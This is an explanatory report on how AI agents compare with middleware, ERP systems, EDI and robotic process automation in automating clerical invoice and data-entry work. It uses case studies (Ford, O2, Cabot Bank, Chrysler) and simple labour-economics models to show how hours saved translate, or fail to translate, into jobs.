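# AI agents and office jobs: the evidence, compared with middleware, ERP systems and robotic process automation

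## Clerical data transfer and what it means to automate or replace it

Clerical data transfer is office work in which a person reads data in one document or system, checks it and enters it in another. Accounts staff do it with invoices, insurance staff with application forms, and personnel staff with timesheets. It is rarely a whole job. The US Labor Department's O*NET OnLine page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists matching order forms with invoices, recording the information and reporting discrepancies, along with filing, answering telephones and preparing payroll.

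Companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Middleware, enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems and robotic process automation (RPA) took on much of the same work earlier. Their effects on clerks are the nearest thing to a precedent for what agents may do.

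Clerical data transfer exists largely because firms' computer systems developed separately. In *New Developments in Practice II*, McKeen and Smith (2002) drew on discussions with senior IT managers to describe how different groups inside a company built or bought systems for stock control, personnel or sales at different times, and designed each one to run alone. The usual result was several points of data entry and several versions of the same data. One company in the discussions found that 70% of its program code only linked applications to one another. Where nobody had written such a link, someone had to copy the data by hand.

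### The path of one invoice

Take a firm that orders 40 office chairs at £90 each, and whose purchasing, warehouse and accounting systems do not exchange data.

In this example, three people type the same purchase into three systems. A buyer types an order for chairs into the purchasing system and sends a copy to accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. When the chairs arrive, a warehouse clerk counts 38. The clerk looks up the product code, because the warehouse uses different codes from purchasing, then types the receipt into the stock system and sends a copy to accounts payable. The supplier then emails an invoice as a PDF. An accounts clerk retypes the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the quantity, the tax and the total into the accounting system. The clerk also has to add the supplier's account number and a code for the type of expense, which the invoice may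 not show.

The accounts clerk next compares the three records, a check that accountants call three-way matching. The order shows what the firm asked for, the receipt shows what came, and the invoice shows what the supplier wants to be paid for. In this case, the invoice is for £3,600 but the chairs in the warehouse are worth £3,420. The clerk can't tell from the documents whether the supplier sent too few chairs, the warehouse miscounted or another box is on its way. So the clerk emails the warehouse, rings the supplier and holds the payment. Eventually a credit note for £180 arrives, and the clerk types that in as well. A manager then approves the corrected amount and the firm pays.

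In *Reengineering Work*, the management consultant Hammer (1990) described Ford's North American accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in the early 1980s. Before Ford could pay a supplier, the department had to match 14 data items across the order, the receiving document and the invoice. Clerks spent most of their time on cases where the items did not match.

That last detail matters for automation because software that completes every clean invoice and hands each mismatch to a clerk might deal with most of the invoices and still leave most of the labour. A case that the automated process cannot complete and passes to a person, such as the 38 chairs, is called an exception.

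Worse, the software may fail to pass on a case that it should have. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how some excited customers of the British mobile operator pre-ordered the same iPhone several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each wanted only one phone. The software had no rule for this, so O2 sent them several.

### Automating a step, abolishing it and cutting a post

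People who talk about "replacing" clerical work may mean any of three things, which often but not always happen together. Task automation means that software takes over a step that a person used to do, while the rest of the process stays the same. For example, a program might copy figures from a supplier's PDF into the accounting system. Process elimination means that the firm redesigns the process so that the step is no longer needed. Job reduction means fewer paid positions, whether through layoffs, unfilled vacancies or cancelled contracts.

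The General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, provides a small example of automating a task without replacing a job. According to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023), the agency used a software bot to survey customers about building leases, which freed an average of 260 hours a year. More than 60 employees had done that surveying by hand, so the saving was at most a little over four hours per person per year, too little to cut a post.

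O2 eliminated a clerical check without automating it. Staff kept checking that orders had gone out even after the order process had become 99.99% accurate, until managers dropped the check. Its effect on jobs is harder to isolate, because the decision was part of a wider clean-up of processes that cut headcount by ten percent, and Lacity and colleagues give no separate figure for the check. In a clearer example from Hammer, a manufacturer let its departments buy inexpensive items directly from approved suppliers with a bank card, so its purchasing department no longer had to process a requisition for each one. The requisition process had often cost more than the goods. Hammer does not attribute any staff cuts to the change.

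Job reduction on its own is the easiest to find, since a firm can move the work elsewhere. O2 had 98 full-time equivalents (a measure of labour explained below) in its British back office in 2005 and 50 in 2009. Over the same years, its outside provider's staff in India grew from 200 to 375. O2 had not yet tried RPA or cleaned up its processes. Anyone who saw only the British figures might have attributed the loss of 48 full-time equivalents to automation.

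Ford is an example of all three at once. Its managers first planned to speed up the existing process with new computer systems, and expected to cut the department by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, which had five people in accounts payable, and changed the process. Under what Ford called "invoiceless processing", the buyer entered each order in a shared database. When goods arrived, the receiving clerk checked the database and either accepted them or sent them back. The computer matched three items, instead of the 14 that people had matched, and prepared the cheque. Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. Where it introduced the new process, headcount fell by 75%. That figure counts posts in the department and doesn't show how many of the clerks left Ford and how many moved to other work there.

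In the chair example, the firm would pay for the 38 chairs that the warehouse accepted, with no invoice for 40 to dispute. The process would produce fewer exceptions for clerks to resolve.

New software does not bring this about by itself. *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle* (2006) describes a similar redesign at Mobil Oil Australia, which largely eliminated invoices and cut the staff paying accounts by almost 75%. Mobil made that change well after installing its ERP system.

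### What each technology takes over

Middleware is software that carries, translates and routes data between separate applications. It spread through large firms in the 1990s, replacing links that programmers had written separately for each pair of systems. It removes the manual copying of data between a firm's own systems. For example, it can pass an order for chairs from purchasing to accounts and convert the product code on the way.

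Programs often exchange such data through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Firms also use an older method, electronic data interchange (EDI), to send each other orders, invoices and similar documents in a standard machine-readable format. A supplier that uses EDI sends the invoice as data, so nobody has to read a PDF.

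An ERP system is a software suite that handles finance, purchasing, stock, personnel and sales in one shared database. Large firms adopted these systems widely in the 1990s. Accounts payable uses the same database that holds the order and the warehouse receipt, but the supplier's invoice still comes from outside the firm.

RPA is software that follows a fixed script and operates other programs through their screens, as a person would. It takes over the clerk's keystrokes, such as copying figures from a spreadsheet into the accounting system, but leaves the three systems separate. O2 first tried RPA in 2010.

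AI agents for supplier invoices began to reach ordinary accounting software around 2025. *Dynamics 365 Business Central* (2025), a July blog post, introduced the public preview of Microsoft's Payables Agent, which takes over reading and coding invoices. According to Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent*, the agent extracts the data from an emailed invoice, matches it to known suppliers and accounting codes, and drafts an entry that a person must approve before posting.

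The Payables Agent handles only emails with PDF attachments, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent*. A later version added three-way matching, as Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* explains. Its stated purpose is still to produce an accurate draft, which doesn't include phoning the supplier about two missing chairs. That is a limit of one cautiously designed product, not of agents in general.

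### Hours, headcounts and occupations

Much of the evidence about these tools comes in units that look interchangeable and are not.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the working time of one full-time employee. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of the 1993 SNA* defines the number of FTEs as total hours worked divided by the average annual hours in full-time jobs. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, then 9,000 hours of invoice work is five FTEs. That work could occupy five full-time clerks, ten half-time clerks or part of a contractor's office in another country. So a company can report "FTEs saved" without having employed any of the people who did the work. Lacity and colleagues put the number of FTEs that O2 "saved or redeployed" through automation in the hundreds, a total that combines labour O2 stopped paying for with people it moved to other tasks.

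Capacity hours are staff hours that an automation programme reports as freed, whether or not anyone cut a position. The standard example is the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *The State of Federal RPA* (2021), which counts 1,499,105 capacity hours from about 1,000 automations across the US government. At 2,080 hours per full-time year, that equals about 720 FTEs, but the agencies presented the hours as time for more important work and did not claim to have cut 720 posts. The hours may also be spread very thinly across staff. The Community of Practice's *RPA Program Playbook* estimated that existing programmes had removed roughly five hours of work per employee.

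Some of these totals are also poorly measured. GSA's 2020 financial report said its bots reclaimed more than 240,000 hours a year. The GSA Office of Inspector General later found that the agency lacked evidence for the savings because it had not checked the hours with the employees who used the bots. The office's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that GSA had since taken appropriate corrective actions. Those actions should make later figures more reliable, but they do not verify the 2020 figure.

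Even an accurate vendor count of the hours a task would have needed without the software doesn't show how a company's headcount will change, because headcount also depends on sales, offshoring and reorganisation.

O2's figures show how much the work saved by automation can differ from the number of jobs cut. Its provider in India had 375 FTEs in 2009 and about 250 on the remaining back-office work in early 2015. Lacity and colleagues estimate that without automation the number would have been closer to 500, because O2's business had grown. Blue Prism, which sold O2 the software, sponsored the research. The estimate implies that automation saved about 250 FTEs, of which roughly half were existing positions and half were positions the provider never needed to create. None of these would appear in a count of O2's own employees. O2 also moved some of its British staff to other services. Saved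 hours can lead to lost jobs, jobs that are never filled, changed jobs or more output, and O2 seems to have had some of each.

A third measure, employment in an occupation, counts the people employed in it across the whole economy, including clerks at firms that never bought the software and clerks who lost one job and found a similar one elsewhere. It leaves out people who do much the same work under a new job title. It is the best evidence on whether clerical employment is falling overall, but poor evidence on the cause.

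*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used how closely US public firms' share prices moved with the use of AI agents to measure each firm's exposure, or how much the technology could affect its prospects. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. This is evidence about hiring plans rather than job losses, because a firm can post fewer jobs while keeping all its current staff.

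### The dispute over agents

Some people who build and invest in AI expect agents to eliminate large numbers of office jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Others expect an effect closer to that of earlier tools, which changed clerks' tasks more than their numbers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) presents the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu's argument that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together, so AI can automate one task without automating the job. For accounts clerks, much depends on whether agents can handle the exceptions. RPA and its predecessors could process the clean invoices but left clerks with the disagreements, which took up most of the hours at Ford. If an agent can also find the cause of a disagreement, get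 the credit note and correct the record, much less work is left for the clerk, and the effect of earlier tools becomes a weaker guide. A firm may still want a person to approve the payment and answer for it, but that could take far fewer people than the department employs now.

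## How hours saved turn into fewer jobs, or do not

The labour that software saves depends on how many cases it completes, how many it passes back and how much time people spend looking after it. A short formula puts these together:

L = V·t·[(1 − a) + a·x·r] + M

*L* is the hours of labour a process needs in a month. *V* is the number of cases, such as invoices, and *t* is the time a person takes to handle one by hand. The firm sends a share *a* of the cases to software. A share *x* of those come back as exceptions, each taking *r* times as long as a normal case. *M* is the time people spend maintaining and supervising the software.

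A hypothetical firm receives 100,000 invoices a month and spends six minutes on each, or 10,000 hours in all. It then sends 60% of them to software (a = 0.6). One in ten of those comes back to a clerk (x = 0.1) and takes twice the normal time (r = 2). Maintenance and supervision take 600 hours a month (M = 600). Clerks now spend 4,000 hours on the 40,000 invoices that never went to the software and 1,200 hours on the 6,000 that came back. With maintenance and supervision, the total is 5,800 hours, 42% less than before.

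An automation team could report a saving of 6,000 hours, because the software received 60,000 invoices that would each have taken a clerk six minutes, but the firm's labour fell by only 4,200 hours. If each exception took ten times as long as a normal case instead of twice as long, clerks would spend 6,000 hours on exceptions alone, and the firm would need 600 more hours of labour than before it bought the software.

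The formula also assumes that the invoices left to clerks take an average amount of time. They probably take longer, because a firm will usually automate the easy ones first. Suppose the 40,000 manual invoices take eight minutes each and the other 60,000 took a little under five before automation. The overall average before automation is still six minutes, but with everything else unchanged, the firm's labour falls only to about 7,130 hours.

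Growth in volume can also use up the saving. In the original example, 30% more invoices would bring the total to 7,360 hours, and about 81% more would bring it back to the original 10,000. Both figures assume that M stays at 600 hours however many invoices arrive. If a person also has to spend a minute approving each invoice that the software completes, supervision grows with volume, and the total would return to 10,000 hours after growth of about 54%.

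AI agents might need fewer checks per case than that suggests. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI carries out several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last output, so the amount of checking does not grow with the number of steps. An agent could read an invoice, match it, code it and draft the payment, with one approval at the end instead of four. But errors accumulate. If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 81% of the time, so the firm does less checking but has more exceptions.

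### From hours to posts

If a full-time clerk works 150 hours a month, the invented firm needed about 67 clerks before it bought the software and needs about 39 afterwards. The formula doesn't determine what happens to the other 28 full-time equivalents. If the saved hours are scattered, as with the GSA's survey bot, there may be no whole post to cut. If they are concentrated in one department, managers have several options, each of which would not show up in some kinds of data.

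| What the firm does | Data that would miss or misread it |
|---|---|
| Lays clerks off | Job postings. Occupation totals also miss it if the clerks find similar work elsewhere. |
| Does not replace clerks who leave (attrition) | Counts of layoffs |
| Avoids hiring as the business grows | Counts of layoffs, and the firm's headcount, which may even rise |
| Releases contractors | The firm's own payroll. National statistics also miss it if the contractors work abroad. |
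| Moves clerks to other work (redeployment) | The firm's total headcount, which does not change. The department's headcount makes it look like job loss. |
| Handles more cases or gives better service | All headcounts. Only volumes, waiting times or error rates would show it. |

Attrition can shrink clerical departments quickly because many people leave each year. If 30% of the firm's clerks leave annually and it replaces none of them, it goes from 67 clerks to 39 in about a year and a half without dismissing anyone.

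Avoided hiring is harder to see because measuring it requires an estimate of what the firm would have done otherwise. With 30% more invoices, the invented firm would have needed about 87 clerks without the software and needs 49 with it. Of the 38 full-time equivalents saved, 18 are existing posts and 20 are posts it never creates. Comparing headcounts before and after would show only the 18 existing posts. If volume grew by 81%, the same comparison would show no effect, although the firm would have needed about 120 clerks without the software.

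Even good records of hours can fail to show a change in what people do. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers and workplaces and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Over the same period, employers reorganised tasks, and some workers took on new ones, such as overseeing AI.

### Which tasks software can take over

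Economists have a theory of what determines *a*, the share of work that a firm can hand to software. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Adding up a column of invoices is routine, but persuading a supplier to issue a credit note is not, because nobody can write down the complete rules for it.

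In their model, output depends on both kinds of task:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) · N^β

R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds R and C, computers can replace people one for one in routine work, but not in non-routine work. The formula multiplies the two brackets, so cheaper and more plentiful routine work makes an hour of non-routine work more valuable. The model therefore predicts that as computers get cheaper, firms use fewer people for routine tasks and want more for non-routine ones.

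US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this reasonably well. Labour in routine tasks began to fall in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Changes in tasks could explain an estimated 60% of the relative shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A count of bookkeepers would not show these changes, because someone who switched from adding columns to investigating discrepancies would still be a bookkeeper.

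One of the paper's examples of a non-routine task was deciphering scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque, which shows how far the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks has moved. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that modern AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn from examples, without a programmer spelling out the procedure. Clerical tasks that are hard to put into rules are therefore much less protected from automation than they were. A task may still be safe for other reasons, such as the consequences of a mistake or a customer's wish to speak to a person.

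### Cheque imaging at Cabot Bank

The same theory doesn't specify how managers will arrange the work that computers can't do. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied this in two departments of "Cabot Bank", a pseudonym for one of the 20 largest banks in the United States. They did 25 interviews over 15 months from April 1998, watched people work, and obtained the bank's productivity and pay records.

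Cabot processed 2.8 million cheques a day. Deposit processing, downstairs, handled the ordinary ones. About 3% needed individual attention, for example because of an overdraft, a stop-payment request or a sum large enough to require a signature check. Those went upstairs to exceptions processing.

In 1994 the bank introduced cheque imaging, which stores a photograph of each cheque on a central computer, and optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the amount from the photograph. Until then a cheque could be in only one place at a time, and clerks spent much of the day looking for cheques.

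| Department and year | Job | Full-time equivalents | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits, 1988 | Proof machine operator | 67 per million cheques | $10.03 |
| Deposits, 1998 | Cheque preparer | 16 per million cheques | $9.51 |
| | Keyer | 15 per million cheques | $10.00 plus bonus |
| | Image balancer | 22 per million cheques | $11.00 |
| Exceptions, before | Clerk handling one type of exception | 650 per 65,000 exceptions | $10.64 |
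| Exceptions, 1998 | Clerk handling all exceptions on an account | 470 per 65,000 exceptions | $13.50 |

Downstairs, a single proof machine operator used to remove the staples, key in each amount, check the total against the deposit slip and find any error. OCR took over much of the keying, though even in 1999 it could read only about 57% of cheques. Managers followed a template from the equipment vendor and divided the remaining work into three narrow jobs. Preparers removed staples and turned the cheques the right way round, keyers typed the amounts that OCR couldn't read, and image balancers traced the errors.

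The preparers earned about 5% less than the old operators, and the image balancers about 10% more. The best keyers made $13.50 an hour with bonuses for speed and accuracy. Managers recruited former operators as image balancers and gave them 36 hours of classroom training, then two weeks of support from an experienced colleague. Most of these recruits made the transition.

The labour needed for a million cheques fell by about a fifth, from 67 full-time equivalents to 53. Yet the department grew from 67 workers to 148, because Cabot was buying other banks and the volume of cheques had nearly tripled. At the old rate the department would have needed about 188 workers. Cabot laid nobody off, but it created about 40 fewer jobs than it otherwise would have.

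Upstairs, separate groups of clerks dealt with overdrafts, stopped payments and signatures. A customer who was short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them, which could send three clerks looking for the same piece of paper. The bank sometimes charged such customers two fees by mistake. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work, and the clerks generally agreed that one person should handle every exception on a given account. Each clerk received 80 hours of training for the broader job.

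The bank began this reorganisation before the imaging system was ready. To the managers' surprise, the number of workers needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day had fallen from 650 to 530 by the end of 1995. Imaging reduced it to 470 a year later. On these figures, reorganisation accounted for two-thirds of the reduction and the technology for one-third. The two effects are not fully separate, however, because managers had designed the new workflow with imaging in mind and might not have reorganised without it.

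The department again avoided layoffs when it lost 180 positions, because about 30% of its staff left each year. High-school graduates had held almost all of those positions. Managers also changed their recruiting in ways that favoured college graduates, whom the department hadn't previously sought. So the existing clerks kept their jobs, but people with similar schooling had fewer openings to apply for, a loss that wouldn't appear in a count of layoffs.

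Most clerks moved up a pay grade after their training. The apparent 27% rise in pay upstairs, from $10.64 to $13.50, overstates the increase because the first figure is an average for the 80% of staff in lower-level jobs in 1993, while the second covers the whole department.

The staffing figures also show that one exception took more than a hundred times as much labour as an ordinary cheque, compared with twice as much in the invented example. Perfecting OCR would have barely affected the larger department.

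Imaging narrowed jobs downstairs and broadened them upstairs, partly because the tasks downstairs were less connected. It made passing information between workers easier. Downstairs, removing staples had little to do with tracing an error, so it became efficient to give each step to a specialist. Upstairs, an overdraft and a stopped payment were often parts of one problem, so it helped for one person to see both. The managers' aims also mattered. The vice-president in charge of exceptions wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", while some other banks installed imaging and kept the narrow jobs.

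Recent theory treats this grouping of tasks as central to how AI will affect employment. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that bundling protects jobs when the bundle is "strong", meaning its tasks can't be separated. AI can remove a task from a "weak" bundle and leave a narrower human job, which is roughly what happened downstairs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) adds that clerks could fare worse, because bundling may protect the senior job while automation eliminates the junior one that used to supply it with finished work. These are models, and direct evidence on how AI changes the grouping of tasks in real projects is still limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

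Pay also depends on which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two US clerical occupations between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mainly their simpler tasks, and their employment fell by about a third while their real pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, and their employment nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson attribute these changes to the number of people who qualify for the work, which shrinks when the remaining tasks are harder and grows when they are easier. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because productivity grew faster than demand for their work. For invoice processing, that explanation seems at least as plausible.

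The pattern also may not hold for AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of ways to measure which jobs AI could affect, describes a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey. They found that automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted job loss as well as stagnant wages, while automation that raised it did not. The inventory clerks' employment moved in the opposite direction, although postings measure hiring over a much shorter period.

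### When cheaper processing creates more work

If software makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) sets out when this extra demand is enough to save jobs. Employment in an industry is L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity customers buy at price p and A is output per worker. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, a 1% rise in A cuts the price by about 1%. Employment then changes by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For example, employment grows by about 1% if ε is 2 and shrinks by about 0.5% if ε is 0.5.

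As productivity rose in American cotton textiles, employment first grew and later fell. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Once most people had the cloth they wanted, further price cuts did little to increase sales. The number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

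Invoice processing looks more like the later period, because a firm doesn't order more chairs when invoices become cheaper to process. Suppose processing makes up 2% of the invented firm's costs. Cutting its labour by 42% lowers the price of the firm's products by less than 1%, even if the software is free and the firm passes on all the savings. That price cut would have to raise sales by about 81% to restore the original clerical hours, which is hardly conceivable.

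A company that sells processing as a service is different, because its price could fall a lot. Even then, some of its new business would be work that other firms' clerks used to do. Similarly, Cabot's extra cheques came largely from the banks it bought, not from customers who wrote more cheques because processing had become cheaper.

Demand for labour can also recover elsewhere in the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish three effects. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in other tasks when production becomes cheaper. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as database design when computers spread. Automation by itself always reduces labour's share of what an industry produces, but total demand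 for labour can rise if the productivity effect is large enough.

Mediocre automation may therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre automation "so-so" technology and suggest automated customer service as an example. In the invented firm, 4,200 hours at £20 an hour are worth £84,000 a month. If the software costs £80,000 a month, the firm gains only £4,000, which will not pay for many jobs. If the software costs £10,000, the same clerical hours disappear, but the firm has £74,000 for lower prices, investment or profit, some of which will create demand for other workers.

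Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, the automation of existing tasks (displacement) reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year, while the creation of new tasks for workers (reinstatement) raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They inferred these effects from changes in labour's share of income in each industry, after allowing for wages and the cost of capital, so other causes of those changes could have affected the estimates. Even so, the estimates are some evidence against assuming that new tasks will always arrive as fast as old ones disappear.

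New tasks do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. At the invented firm, the software took over invoice work equal to 32 full-time posts and added 600 hours of maintenance and supervision, equal to four. Some of those four posts may well go to software specialists instead of clerks.

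## Middleware, data interchange and APIs

In 1958 airlines began ordering spare parts from manufacturers in a common computer format, the first system of electronic data interchange (EDI). By 1990 tens of thousands of companies used EDI, according to *EDI Business Integration Issues* (1990), a report by the market research firm INPUT. EDI removes retyping when documents pass between firms, and middleware does the same between systems inside a firm. Both require people to agree beforehand what each field means, so that the software never has to interpret a document.

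### One order, from buyer to seller

Suppose the firm that wants 40 office chairs at £90 each connects its purchasing system to the supplier's order system. The order then goes through seven steps.

1. The buyer types the order into the purchasing system, as before, and a program extracts the product code, quantity, price and delivery date.
2. Translation software puts each item into the field that a standard assigns to it. The two main standards are X12, which is American, and the United Nations' EDIFACT.
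3. The buyer's computer transmits the message, often through a network company that holds it until the seller's computer collects it.
4. The seller's translation software maps each field to the matching field in its own order system. It may also replace the buyer's product code with the seller's.
5. The order system validates the data. For example, it checks that the customer has an account, that the product exists and that £90 is the current price.
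6. The seller's system sends back an acknowledgement, so the buyer doesn't have to ring up to ask whether the order arrived.
7. If a check fails, the order goes into an error queue, where a person finds out what is wrong.

With electronic data interchange, the seller's order clerk no longer has to open the post, type in the order and check the typing. Somebody at the buyer's end still has to decide what to buy and enter it once. Some of the clerk's work also remains. O'Callaghan and Turner (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange Concepts and Issues*, point out that people sometimes have to complete or correct a paper order before processing it, and that a computer can't correctly interpret an order that contains any ambiguity or error. A person has to handle those orders, which cancels many of the benefits of sending them electronically.

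EDI alone also doesn't resolve the shortfall when the 38 chairs arrive instead of 40. It helps more if the supplier sends an electronic notice of what it has shipped. The warehouse clerk can then check the boxes against the notice and the order, and the firm can pay without an invoice, much as Ford did. INPUT notes that firms can do this without EDI, but EDI makes it much easier.

Sending documents faster can even create exceptions. Polaroid's accounts payable department usually matched about 70% of supplier invoices to warehouse receipts. Its managers worried that EDI would lower the rate, because electronic invoices often arrived before the supplier had shipped the goods.

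The seller avoids retyping orders only if it connects EDI to its own order system. INPUT estimated that as many as 60–85% of the companies using EDI in 1990 had not made that connection. Their staff read the data off one computer and typed it into another, which made the first computer "no more functional than a facsimile machine". Some firms did this because connecting the systems seemed to cost more than it would save.

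A firm that receives some orders by EDI and the rest on paper has to maintain both processes. O'Callaghan and Turner therefore advise firms to move as many documents of one type as possible to EDI before starting on another type, so that they can release the staff who process the paper version.

### Links, queues, brokers and APIs

The simplest way to connect two systems is a point-to-point link, a program that a firm's developers write for that pair alone. This works well only when there are few systems. If each of 20 systems exchanges data with all the others, the firm needs 190 links (20 × 19 / 2, because each link joins two systems). A twenty-first system would need 20 more.

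A message broker is a program that receives data from each system, translates it and passes it to the systems that need it. With a broker, 20 systems need only 20 connections, and adding another system takes one more. The saving is smaller in practice, because few firms need every pair of systems to communicate, and somebody still has to write the broker's translation and routing rules, although these are kept in one place. McKeen and Smith found that with point-to-point links, changing one application could cause unforeseen damage in others, while a broker made it relatively easy to replace a single system.

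Brokers usually use message queues, which store a message until the receiving system is ready for it. If the warehouse system is down overnight, the chair order waits in the queue and goes through in the morning. Without a queue, a clerk might have to notice that the order was missing and enter it again.

An API suits cases where one program needs information from another immediately. The purchasing system could use the supplier's API to check whether 40 chairs are in stock while the buyer is still filling in the order. This catches some mistakes before they become exceptions, while the buyer is there to correct them. AI agents can use the same APIs.

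### Where integration fails

Two systems can exchange a correctly formatted message but interpret it differently. If the buyer's system counts chairs and the seller's counts boxes of two, an order for "40" passes every check and 80 chairs arrive. The securities industry had a similar problem in the 1960s, when many stocks and bonds had issuers with similar names. Jaenike, a former chairman of the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for US banks and brokers, recalls that the confusion caused huge numbers of wrong deliveries. The American Bankers Association set up a committee in 1964 to give every security its own number. The industry took until the early 1970s to make the numbers compulsory, longer than many software projects take.

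Bad data at the source is another cause of failure. Middleware will deliver an out-of-date price to five systems just as it would a correct one, and a clerk who might have noticed the error while retyping the order no longer sees the price.

Old systems may have no interface that other programs can use. McKeen and Smith explain that in many of them, the code for the screens, the business rules and the exchange of data is so tangled that developers can't easily separate it. A firm can rebuild or replace such a system, which is slow and expensive, or use software that reads and fills in its screens. Robotic process automation later took this second approach much further.

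Finally, every link costs money, and many never save enough to cover it. Suppose it costs £2,000 to connect one supplier, and a clerk paid £20 an hour takes six minutes to enter an invoice by hand. Each electronic invoice saves £2, so the link pays for itself after 1,000 invoices. That takes two months if the supplier sends 500 invoices a month, but more than 40 years if it sends two. Common standards reduce the cost, but partners do not always share one. The Canadian insurer Manulife had to use four different mechanisms to communicate with four banks, according to ADTmag's *The Big Shift*. So a firm that has invested heavily in EDI may still receive paper or PDF invoices from its small suppliers, which clerks have to type in.

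### What Chrysler and the grocers saved

The most careful estimate of EDI's value comes from a study of the car maker Chrysler. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analysed about a decade of performance data from the company's assembly centres. To separate EDI's effect on plant costs from other influences, they controlled for production volume, the mix of vehicles, the complexity of the parts, new models and engineering changes.

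"Business Value of Information Technology: A Study of Electronic Data Interchange" (1995) estimated that better exchange of information with suppliers saved Chrysler about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total savings to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year across the company.

Most of the $60 comes from keeping fewer spare parts and paying for fewer rushed deliveries, which a plant can do if its suppliers know sooner and more accurately what it needs. The other $40 or so, roughly $90 million a year, includes the clerical saving, but also savings on printing and postage. Well over half of the benefit therefore had little to do with clerks. The study's estimates are in dollars per vehicle, so they don't show how many clerical posts Chrysler cut, if any.

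At about the same time, the grocery industry produced figures that seem larger. Zimmerman (1995) reported that EDI saved retailers $23 on a typical transaction, direct suppliers about $18, wholesalers $11.30 and brokers between $4.62 and $8.06. The figures came from a survey by the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, sponsored by the Joint Industry Project on Efficient Consumer Response, a campaign by 11 trade associations to get more grocers to adopt practices such as EDI.

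The retailers' figure of $23 seems too high to be a saving in typing alone. A clerk at Cabot Bank earned about $10 an hour in the 1990s, so $23 would have paid for more than two hours of work. The figure may include the cost of tracing errors, or a share of overheads such as rent and managers' salaries. Companies interviewed for INPUT's report similarly put the "fully burdened" cost of a paper purchase order at $50, against $2 to $5 for an electronic one. A fully burdened cost includes overheads such as rent, which a firm keeps paying, at least for a while, after it stops typing orders.

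Supermarket News (1995) added that some companies had removed "entire layers" of manual processing, but gave no job numbers. It also described a pilot in which the Texas grocery chain H-E-B and the food manufacturer Pillsbury used EDI to support a new way of restocking shops. Inventory fell by 15–50% across two product categories, and sales volume rose by 10–30%. Staff at both companies spent less time managing orders and more on merchandising. The pilot seems to have changed their jobs and raised output, although the new restocking method probably contributed more than EDI did.

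### What happened to the staff

Direct evidence on staffing is thin. The best of it comes from cheques and tax returns, where public agencies published figures.

In securities trading, the aim is straight-through processing, in which a trade goes from agreement to settlement (the exchange of the security for payment) without anyone re-entering or repairing the data. Clerks struggled to keep up with the paperwork when average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange tripled between 1964 and 1968. The SEC Historical Society describes clerks working seven-day weeks and brokers hiring third shifts, and the exchange had to close on Wednesdays so that they could catch up.

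The remedy was mostly process elimination. From 1973 the Depository Trust Company recorded changes of ownership in its books, so brokers no longer had to deliver most certificates. Jaenike estimates that trading later reached about a hundred times the volume that had overwhelmed the back offices. Firms could hardly have handled that by hand, so the change probably saved labour mostly by sparing them from hiring more clerks. However, Jaenike gives no staff numbers, and it is hard to say how much trading there would have been without the change.

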